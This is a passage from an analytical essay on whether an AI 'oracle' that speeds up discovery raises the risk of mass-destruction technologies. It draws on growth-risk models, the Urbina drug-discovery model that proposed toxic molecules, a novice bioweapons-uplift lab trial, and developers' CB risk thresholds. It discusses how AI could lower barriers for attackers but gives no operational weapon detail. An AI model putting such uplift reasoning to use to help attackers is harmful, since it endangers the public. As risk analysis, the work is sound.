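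A planner's response can shift this threshold in favor of speed. Once safety spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β describes how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices of consumption. With the values from the simulation, the limit on ζ is 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this advantage because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of safety equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself.

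### Where the case for acceleration may fail for an oracle

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², a safety factor that improves only with the date. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and civilization has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. An oracle would cause this kind of uneven acceleration because it speeds up reasoning but not clinical trials or legislatures.

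The wealth effect may also come too late, because an oracle's answers make people richer only after somebody turns them into products, while an easy destructive technique needs hardly any production. Some evidence suggests that rich societies turn toward safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research spending and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these changes took decades, and the evidence is only correlational.

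Another weakness is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a policymaker who sets the best level of safety for the whole world. They acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of speed, and Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition is a world without such a policymaker. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, similarly objects that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The model also leaves out the possibility of a small group that wants a catastrophe and ignores the policymaker's rules.

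A reader in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, points out that risk may be low now but very high at its peak, in which case stagnation might be better than speeding through the peak. The reader also suggests lowering the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) claims that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster technological development involves no tradeoff between consumption and safety until growth reaches that rate, after which more speed adds risk. Doing decades of research in a few months could well push growth above that rate, since the things that make people safer would have little time to keep up.

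### How much risk growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs growth against risk to ask when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Clancy's *When Technology Goes Bad* describes an example from the 2023 version. In it, AI raises growth in income per person from 2 to 10 percent a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. Jones calculates that if doubling a person's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, people would choose to run the AI for 40 years. Their incomes would rise more than 50-fold, and they would have a one-in-three chance of extinction.

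Although the example states the risk per year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner read Jones's model as tying it to growth itself. On that reading, the total risk depends on how much income grows, however quickly it does so, and an AI that got people to the same income in 20 years would carry the same one-in-three risk.

In such a model, stopping helps but slowing down does not. In an earlier paper, Jones compared growth to Russian roulette, because a few new ideas might cause massive loss of life. He found that under many standard assumptions about preferences, safety eventually takes priority over growth, and the best growth rate sometimes falls to zero. This suggests another way an oracle could raise total risk. With faster discovery, a society that would otherwise have stopped in time might make a dangerous discovery before it decides to stop.

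*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs growth from AI against extinction, and the planner's choice depends heavily on preferences. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than in Jones's example, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth, but accepts far more if it falls more slowly. The paper also considers a yearly risk that, if nobody reduces the danger, rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles. This is the opposite of the falling part of the Kuznets curve, where risk declines as consumption grows.

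### Clancy's estimate for science

Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, quantified the tradeoff for ordinary science. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighed this benefit against the risk that advances in biology will let more people make deadly viruses. He modeled that danger as a "time of perils" that begins when science reaches a certain point, with a higher annual risk from then on.

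If the new dangers had no chance of ending civilization, they would have to kill more than about 0.15 percent of the population each year, or roughly 12 million people at today's population, to outweigh the benefits of science. Clancy judged the best available forecasts of these deaths to be substantially lower.

Those forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-term risks and made predictions. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave an 8 percent chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 1.5 percent. For 2100, the figures were 10.25 and 4 percent.

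If these medians describe a single path over time, the experts expected a yearly risk of about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050, falling to about 0.05 percent between 2050 and 2100. This looks like a temporary period of danger, which the argument for speed depends on. The superforecasters' yearly risk barely falls, from about 0.06 to 0.05 percent.

The two groups disagreed more about the worst outcomes. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters', and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts imply that people should not speed up science if they value the long-term future at more than 100 years of present well-being. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, people should object to faster science only if they place an enormous value on the long-term future. Clancy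 leans toward the superforecasters, but nobody has yet been able to test either group's forecasts about extinction.

He also describes a case in which speed clearly does harm. Suppose AI develops on its own schedule and will eventually remove the threat of biological weapons. Faster biology would then bring the weapons forward but not the protection, and many people who could have been saved would die. An oracle is different because it could speed up both, though not necessarily by the same amount. Clancy's figures are a poor guide to the size of the danger from an oracle, because they describe better-run scientific institutions, not a tenfold jump in the pace of discovery.

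### What a record without black balls shows

All these calculations assume that *p* is greater than zero. If the urn contains no black balls, an oracle cannot draw one.

The historical record is partly reassuring. No civilization appears to have destroyed itself with its own invention, though inventions have helped some civilizations destroy others. Bostrom writes that European technologies for crossing oceans and projecting force could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia.

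In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok uses the absence of a black ball so far to put an upper bound on how common they could be. He counts at least 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers, and estimates that people have made between 220 million and 1 billion draws. Drawing no black balls would be more likely than not only if the chance per draw were below about 1 in 300 million on the low estimate, or 1 in 1.4 billion on the high one.

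The earlier 1 in 10,000 chance of a black ball per discovery applies to much larger discoveries, made at 100 a year. At that pace since 1800, people would have had about a 10 percent chance of avoiding a black ball until now, so the estimate is somewhat pessimistic. But an invention from 1800 could hardly have ended civilization, and if only the roughly 8,000 discoveries since 1945 count, the chance of having avoided one rises to about 45 percent.

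Even a long record of safe discovery is weak evidence that a sudden burst of discovery would be safe. Suppose people have made *n* draws without hitting a black ball, and the true chance of hitting one is 1 in *n* per draw. They had a 37 percent chance of getting this far, so their record is not surprising. But if an oracle helped them make another *n* draws, they would have a 63 percent chance of hitting a black ball. Tabarrok similarly calculates that if invention keeps growing at its present rate, people might make 3 billion inventions a year in 200 years. Even at the lowest of his break-even rates, they would have only about a 12 percent chance of getting through one such year.

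Tabarrok adds that the record cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true. He borrows Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day, which grows more confident of its safety until just before Thanksgiving. Tabarrok goes too far when he concludes that people learn nothing about black balls from drawing white ones, since his own limits show that they learn something about the rate. But he is right that white balls cannot prove that the rate is zero. To establish that, he says, people would need to empty the urn or find a theory that explains why no black ball can exist. Nobody has confirmed such a theory, though one candidate is that anything cheap and powerful enough to destroy civilization could also be used to build a tougher one.

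Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be here to examine the record, so any observers will find that they have survived, however likely extinction was. On one view, they therefore can't learn anything about the risk from the absence of past extinctions.

Survivorship bias matters less for devastation as Bostrom defines it. An invention that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the lack of any such record is evidence that these inventions have been rare. It is much weaker evidence about inventions that would leave no survivors.

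### Antidotes and the order of discovery

Tabarrok's main objection is that the urn model treats draws as independent, even though one invention can make another safe. For instance, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could reduce the danger from an engineered disease. He argues that if every black ball has an antidote, people should draw widely and quickly.

Drawing several balls at once helps a little, because a black ball and its antidote may come out together. Suppose an urn has 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out in an earlier batch than the antidote about 45 percent of the time. The odds are worse if there are several black balls. With five black balls, each with its own antidote, and one ball drawn at a time, every antidote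 comes out before its black ball only once in 32 times.

Faster discovery would reduce total risk if civilization can survive for a while after drawing a black ball. If a black ball is due in 10 years and its antidote in 30, the world is vulnerable for 20 years. If all research goes ten times faster, they arrive after 1 and 3 years, and the world is vulnerable for only 2.

A reader replied that a protective technology has to be deployed as well as discovered. One user in one place may be enough for a dangerous technology to do its harm, while a protective one may have to work everywhere, all the time. The reader allowed that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, which favors the defenders. But if deployment takes ten years however fast research goes, faster research shortens the vulnerable period in the example from 30 years to 12, not from 20 to 2.

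Another reader objected that calling something a Type-1 black ball already assumes that ordinary protection will fail, because such a technology by definition devastates civilization by default. Tabarrok answered that a new vaccine or drug could still remove the danger, unless the definition rules this out. Tabarrok's argument works only if every black ball has an antidote, which Bostrom does not assume. Tabarrok infers this from how rare black balls seem to be and how powerful technology is in general, but neither guarantees that a particular weapon has an antidote.

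They also disagreed about whether people can tell good draws from bad ones in advance. Tabarrok thinks they can't, because the distant effects of research are too uncertain. If nuclear war kills billions, quantum mechanics will have turned out to be a black ball, though nobody could have known that when it was developed. His critic thinks people can often make a good guess about whether a technology will raise or lower the risk. When they can't, the critic would rather they learn more before speeding up.

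The urn metaphor is also misleading about order, because a hand can reach any ball in an urn but researchers can make some discoveries only after others. No one could use Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, for example, until fission was discovered. Dangerous discoveries may also cluster, since a finding that opens a field makes related discoveries easier. A safe record in one field is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. An invention's color also depends on what people already have, so a weapon that would be black in a world without a defense could be gray if a defense already existed.

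Because an oracle speeds up reasoning more than experiments, it could also bring a weapon into the world before a defense that would otherwise have arrived at the same time. If the weapon needs only reasoning and the defense needs ten years of experiments, both come sooner, but the world spends about a decade with the weapon and no defense, which it would otherwise have avoided.

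## How an answer could open an easy route to mass destruction

Premise 4 of the argument is that many people could use the dangerous answer. An oracle could make this more likely by finding an easier method than human researchers would. It could also help people carry out the method.

### The search for the cheapest route

A research group usually stops looking once it has a method that works, but someone with an oracle can keep asking for a cheaper one at almost no cost per question.

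Suppose each possible route to some destructive effect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being easy enough for a small group to use. If the routes are independent, the formula for draws from the urn also applies here. Ten routes give about a 1 percent chance that at least one is easy enough, a hundred give about 10 percent, and a thousand give about 63 percent. A wider search with the oracle makes people more likely to find an easy route if one exists, but it doesn't make any route easier.

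The search matters for known weapons as well as new ones, since a cheap enough way to make a known weapon could turn a gray ball black. Bostrom argues for discouraging research into one possible way of enriching uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this.

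But real routes are not independent, because many need the same rare material or run into the same physical limit. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a shared obstacle rules out every easy route, and that without such an obstacle each route has a 1 in 100 chance of being easy. The average chance per route is still 1 in 1,000, and a search of ten routes still has about a 1 percent chance of finding an easy one. But a search of a thousand routes now has about a 10 percent chance instead of 63 percent, and searching more routes adds almost nothing. Nuclear weapons seem to be close to this case, because every known design needs fissile material.

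If the obstacle did not exist, though, about ten of the thousand routes would be easy. A government that banned the materials for one of them would leave the others open.

An oracle would also make mistakes about routes that nobody has tested. Suppose one route in a thousand is actually cheap, and the oracle wrongly rates 1 percent of the others as cheap too. For every thousand routes, it then reports about eleven as cheap, of which ten fail. Asking only for the cheapest may not help, because a route can top the list because the oracle underestimated its cost. A group would have to try several routes, and each failure takes time and money. These errors protect least when the materials are common, since each attempt is then cheap.

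### A search that produced 40,000 candidates

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which shows how widely an AI model can search for dangerous molecules. They normally used their model to propose medicines with low toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

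MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* cited the result as recently as September 2026, but added that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

Urbina's experiment is strong evidence that AI can search widely, but weak evidence that it can find a weapon that is easy to make and use. The model ranked molecules by their predicted effect on the body, not by whether an amateur could make them, and its predictions of toxicity may be wrong. A person would still have had to choose a molecule, obtain the ingredients, make it, keep it stable and spread it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps.

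### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom shows how ease trades off against destructiveness with two cases, "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom", which each require a five-person team to work for a year. The nuclear case might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability because most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. The biological case does count because a single release would kill billions, so only one group would have to succeed. Bostrom expects that one probably would within a few years.

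Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or 1.2 billion of 8 billion people. The number of successful attacks needed to reach it depends on how many people each attack kills.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1.2 billion or more | 1 |

Fewer attacks might be enough, because devastation also includes a fall of more than half in world GDP, which the loss of several hundred large cities could cause well before 1.2 billion people had died. In the easy-nukes story, Bostrom thinks there would plausibly be hundreds of people who would each destroy at least one city. They would not need to organize a conspiracy, which would be very hard for a group that size. The world has so many people that several hundred could each attack without knowing about the others.

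### How many people might attack

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people whom no threat of punishment would deter from causing mass destruction. In a population of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

Nobody has measured this share, and Bostrom supports it mainly by pointing to the variety of human motives. Some people might attack out of ideological hatred, for revenge, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what would happen. He also expects a first attack to make the idea more familiar. He offers a partial comparison with hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for money, but grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

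Most of the 8,000 could not act on their wishes. The number who could is:

capable attackers = 8,000 × share with the answer × share with the materials × share with the skill

The shares in this table are invented, to show how much each one matters.

| Situation | Have the answer | Can get the materials | Have the skill | Capable attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public answer, everyday materials | 50% | 90% | 50% | 1,800 |
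| Public answer, laboratory needed | 50% | 2% | 5% | 4 |
| Closely held answer, everyday materials | 0.1% | 90% | 50% | about 4 |
| Closely held answer, laboratory needed | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 0.008 |

If each attack killed a million people, 1,800 attackers would be enough to cause devastation, while 4 would fall far short. If one attack could kill billions, even one of the 4 would be enough. Suppose each of them had a 5 percent chance of carrying out an attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack would be 64 percent within five years and 98 percent within twenty.

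An oracle could raise all three shares. It supplies the answer, can tutor people who lack the skill, and may find a route that replaces rare materials with common ones. Replacing the materials could have the largest effect. In the table, when the share of people who can get the materials rises from 2 to 90 percent, the number of attackers is multiplied by 45, even if nobody becomes more skilled.

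Multiplying the shares assumes that they are unrelated, which is unlikely. People who want to cause mass destruction will look for the answer and practice the skills, so there may be more capable attackers than the formula predicts. But there may be fewer if the hatred or delusion that motivates an attack makes patient technical work harder.

### Why halving the apocalyptic residual might help little

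One response would be to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, such as by improving mental health care or reducing extremism. Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive an undiscovered weapon would be. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill 10 million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore just as uncertain. If it took only one, cutting 8,000 attackers to 4,000 would still leave far too many. Halving helps only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000.

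A short calculation gives the same range. Let *R* be the number of attackers, and suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten from 1 up to 10^*k*. The chance that *R* attackers are enough is then log₁₀(*R*)/*k*, as long as *R* is no greater than 10^*k*. Halving *R* reduces this chance by:

relative reduction = 0.30 / log₁₀(*R*)

For 8,000 attackers, the reduction is about 8 percent. It is 10 percent for 1,000 attackers and 5 percent for a million, so Bostrom's estimate fits any number of attackers in between.

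The same formula gives a more hopeful result when there are few attackers. If only 8 people are both willing and able, halving their number cuts the risk by a third. If obstacles leave only 8 of 8,000 willing people able to act, the risk falls by 77 percent. Persuasion is unlikely ever to shrink the apocalyptic residual a thousandfold, but scarce materials and difficult laboratory work might reduce the number of people who can act by that much.

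Bostrom also says that a black-ball technology might be hard to use for its first several years, when perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory could use it. During that time, screening those specialists would noticeably reduce the risk. An oracle that coached beginners through the difficult parts could shorten this period.

### Materials, money and organization

The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that a detailed answer is of little use without the materials. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the war. According to the historical work that Bostrom cites, the spying saved it only a year or two. The same secrets would have been almost useless to a small group, which could not have produced the plutonium or enriched uranium.

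Biological weapons take less industry to make. The Singapore newspaper Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that Australian experts think AI does not yet make it easy for ordinary people to produce them, because the work takes professional skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. That sum would stop many individuals, but a small group could raise it. The experts also worry that the practical barrier will keep falling as laboratories become more automated. The Romanian outlet Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing the Guardian, adds that some of the biological materials are hard to obtain.

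Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known example of a group that tried to overcome these obstacles. It had thousands of members, plenty of money, university-trained scientists and its own chemical plant. In March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. It had also tried to make biological weapons, but its attacks with them caused no known deaths. Bostrom cites a 2011 study of the cult by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who concluded that chemical weapons seem to be more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want to kill many people.

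Aum had far more resources than most groups and still killed far fewer people than it intended, which is reassuring. But it had the motive, money and buildings, and much of what it lacked was working knowledge. An oracle would be more useful to a group like Aum than to a lone attacker with no laboratory. Even with better answers, Aum might still have failed, because it worked hastily and in secret and had repeated accidents.

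An oracle could also reduce the number of people a plot needs. Suppose each member has a 10 percent chance of ruining the plan by quitting, making a serious mistake or talking to the police. A plot with 50 members then has about a 0.5 percent chance of avoiding this, while a plot with 5 has a 59 percent chance. If an oracle replaced most of the specialists, the group would be easier to keep secret and cheaper to run.

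### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as a feel for when an experiment is going wrong. Historians and sociologists of weapons programs have long argued that people who lack it are limited in what they can do with a written design.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The designers had learned much of their judgment from older colleagues and from nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing the weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the craft. That would partly put a ball back in the urn, which Bostrom says is impossible. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state biological weapons programs struggled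 to reproduce results from documents alone, and that they depended on stable teams and good management, which secrecy made harder to maintain.

However, these state programs may be a poor guide to what small groups would need. Governments wanted weapons that they could produce in quantity, store for years and deliver reliably. A group that wants to cause one disaster could accept a much cruder weapon.

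Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, biosecurity scientists at the nonprofit SecureBio, think people rely too much on this barrier. Their paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divides laboratory know-how by how long it takes to learn. A beginner can pick up manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The scientists note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so a great many people have the basic skills. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't need it.

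An oracle would help with some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Jia and colleagues describe a "weak" kind, which experts could put into words but usually don't. An oracle could supply much of this, especially if a user could describe a failure and ask what went wrong. It can't supply a second kind, muscle memory, though it can tell people what to practice. A third kind belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together, and an oracle could replace it only in part.

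None of this would offer much protection against a Type-1 black ball, which is easy to use by definition. But the importance of tacit knowledge is a reason to think that few dangerous techniques are easy to use, which lowers the chance that a search will find one that is.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading chat models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The chat models ran without the AI companies' safety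 filters.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. On the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The AI group got further on average, and more people in it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

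Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Over the course of the trial, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out two of the obstacles discussed above, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They did each task separately, so nobody had to carry out a complete project.

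The laboratory cases in the table of attackers assumed that 5 percent of people have the skill, which is close to the completion rate in both groups. The pooled analysis put the effect of AI on completing the core tasks at 2.35-fold at most. As a rough estimate, an effect of that size would increase the number of capable attackers from 4 to about 9. This increase would matter for a weapon that kills billions, but would make little difference for one that destroys a single city.

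The models of 2025 also gave much worse answers than an ideal oracle would. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a second analysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One step, choosing components from a list, required no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But the participants' notebooks showed that 27 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another 4 had used a wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 41 percent.

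Bad advice from the models was one reason for these failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. A trial with current models might therefore show a larger benefit, but nobody has published one.

AI already helps novices considerably with tasks they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent and often brought them near or above the level of human experts. The one exception was a test with long written answers, on which novices did about as well without AI. These results contrast with the laboratory trial, as one would expect if answers were improving faster than people's ability to act on them.

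### What developers say about known and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's documents, this threshold covers weapons that somebody has already developed. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it could replace the extremely specialized experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

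According to the notes, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had probably crossed CB-1. The company considered the catastrophic risk that remained with safeguards in place "very low but not negligible". Gentic.news reports that Anthropic later judged Claude Mythos 5 to have met CB-1 but not CB-2, and applied protections for both. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that this model did not reach CB-2 either, according to a review MCNAIR posted on the online forum LessWrong.

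Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the definition of the novel-weapons threshold. According to the trading platform Webull, the company rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, but stressed that it was quite uncertain about novel ones. These ratings depend partly on safeguards, which have failed before. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of misuse.

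OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly distinguishes helping novices create known threats from helping experts create new ones. In July 2025, as a precaution, the company began treating some of its models as if they could help novices in this way.

Critics have questioned how Anthropic reaches its judgments on novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the August definition considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help. MCNAIR points out that the assessments rely heavily on tests that need many hours of human work, and it could find no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. The article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias developers toward concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. These criticisms concern the quality of the evidence, and none shows that a model has reached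 CB-2.

The misuse that Anthropic has reported involves trained scientists more than novices. In September 2026 it said it had stopped several researchers whose work could have supported biological weapons (The Indian Express, *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*). It could not always tell whether they had a legitimate medical purpose. The company said its older models could not have meaningfully helped a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but its newer ones can handle far more complex science.

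Digi24 quotes Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, as saying that in cases like these AI amplifies existing expertise. There is less evidence about amateurs. Police in India investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others had used chatbots to look for information about making a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

A Type-1 black ball would not fit neatly under either of Anthropic's thresholds, because it would be a new weapon, as in CB-2, that people with basic training could use, as in CB-1. Discovering it might take a well-resourced team and a very capable model, but anyone who then learned the method could use it without a model. Tests of how much a model helps novices with known weapons would not have given any warning.

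## The time between a dangerous answer and a defense

Premise 5 of the argument is that a dangerous answer arrives before an adequate defense. The defense gap runs from the day someone can use the dangerous capability to the day an adequate defense is in place. An oracle could make both days come sooner, so the gap could grow or shrink.

### The attacker's clock and the defender's clock

An attacker has to get the answer (disclosure), make it work (replication) and prepare to use it. Defenders have to recognize the threat, then design, test, produce and deploy a countermeasure. The table uses invented figures for a threat that takes some laboratory work.

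| Step | Months without an oracle | Months with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: disclosure | 6 | 1 |
| Attack: replication | 18 | 6 |
| Attack: preparation | 6 | 5 |
| Capability usable after | 30 | 12 |
| Defense: recognition | 3 | 1 |
| Defense: design | 12 | 1 |
| Defense: testing | 10 | 7 |
| Defense: production | 8 | 8 |
| Defense: deployment | 12 | 12 |
| Defense in place after | 45 | 29 |
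| Defense gap | 15 | 17 |

An oracle shortens the time before a dangerous answer spreads, because anyone with access can ask the same question even if the first person to ask keeps the answer secret. It also speeds up replication by explaining why attempts fail, though somebody still has to do the laboratory work. It could help defenders identify an unfamiliar weapon from early reports, design a countermeasure and reduce the number of candidates to test, but it does little to speed up the work of factories and clinics.

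In this example, the oracle makes the attack possible 18 months sooner and the defense ready 16 months sooner, so the gap between them grows by two months. The gap grows whenever the oracle saves the attacker more time than it saves the defender. If the attack also required a factory that took three years to build, the defense would be ready first, with or without an oracle.

The table's figures are for attackers and defenders who start at the same time. But an attacker has no reason to announce the answer, so defenders may learn of it only from the first attack. The gap is then the full time they need for a defense, which is 45 months without an oracle and 29 months with one. In this case the oracle shortens the gap, although the attack also comes sooner.

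Telling everyone about the danger would let defenders start work sooner, but it could also help attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing software code usually helps defenders, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret and programmers who know about them can change the code. An army gains much less by publishing a map of its land mines. A weapon that is easy to make but slow to defend against is more like the land mines, so privately warning people who can build the defense would usually be safer than publishing.

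### The Covid-19 vaccine

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known example of a fast defense, and designing them took very little of the total time. These are the main dates for the vaccine made by the American company Moderna.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists make the virus's genome public | 0 |
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
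| March 16, 2020 | The first volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| July 27, 2020 | The final-stage trial begins | 198 |
| December 18, 2020 | The United States authorizes emergency use | 342 |

Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on December 2, 2020. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

If an oracle had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, authorization would have come after 340 days instead of 342. The final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them caught Covid-19 to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. An oracle could have helped plan the trials but could not have made the infections happen sooner. Governments saved more time by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

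The two-day design also depended on years of work on vaccines against related coronaviruses. From that work, researchers already knew which viral protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Design would take longer for an unfamiliar disease, and an oracle could contribute more.

Worldwide distribution took longer than development. By the end of 2021, nearly two years after the design was ready, almost 60 percent of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than 10 percent of people in low-income countries had. The World Health Organization estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. The vaccines were also an incomplete defense. They prevented most severe illness, but new variants still infected many vaccinated people.

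### The years between fission and the bomb

Nuclear fission took a long time to turn into a weapon. About six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission in December 1938 and the first test of an atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test.

Physicists recognized the danger early. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt in August 1939, and in March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that an atomic bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Most of the remaining time and money went into producing plutonium and enriched uranium.

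Governments used this warning mainly to build the bomb. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would get one first, but Bostrom notes that they continued after Germany's defeat. American physicists did stop publishing on fission in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

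There is still no full defense against nuclear weapons. Interceptors can stop some missiles, but no country can count on stopping a large attack. Bostrom thinks it may be impossible to build technology that protects against nuclear weapons. Deterrence, treaties and the scarcity of fissile material have reduced the danger instead. Making the weapons also required large plants, which later inspectors could look for.

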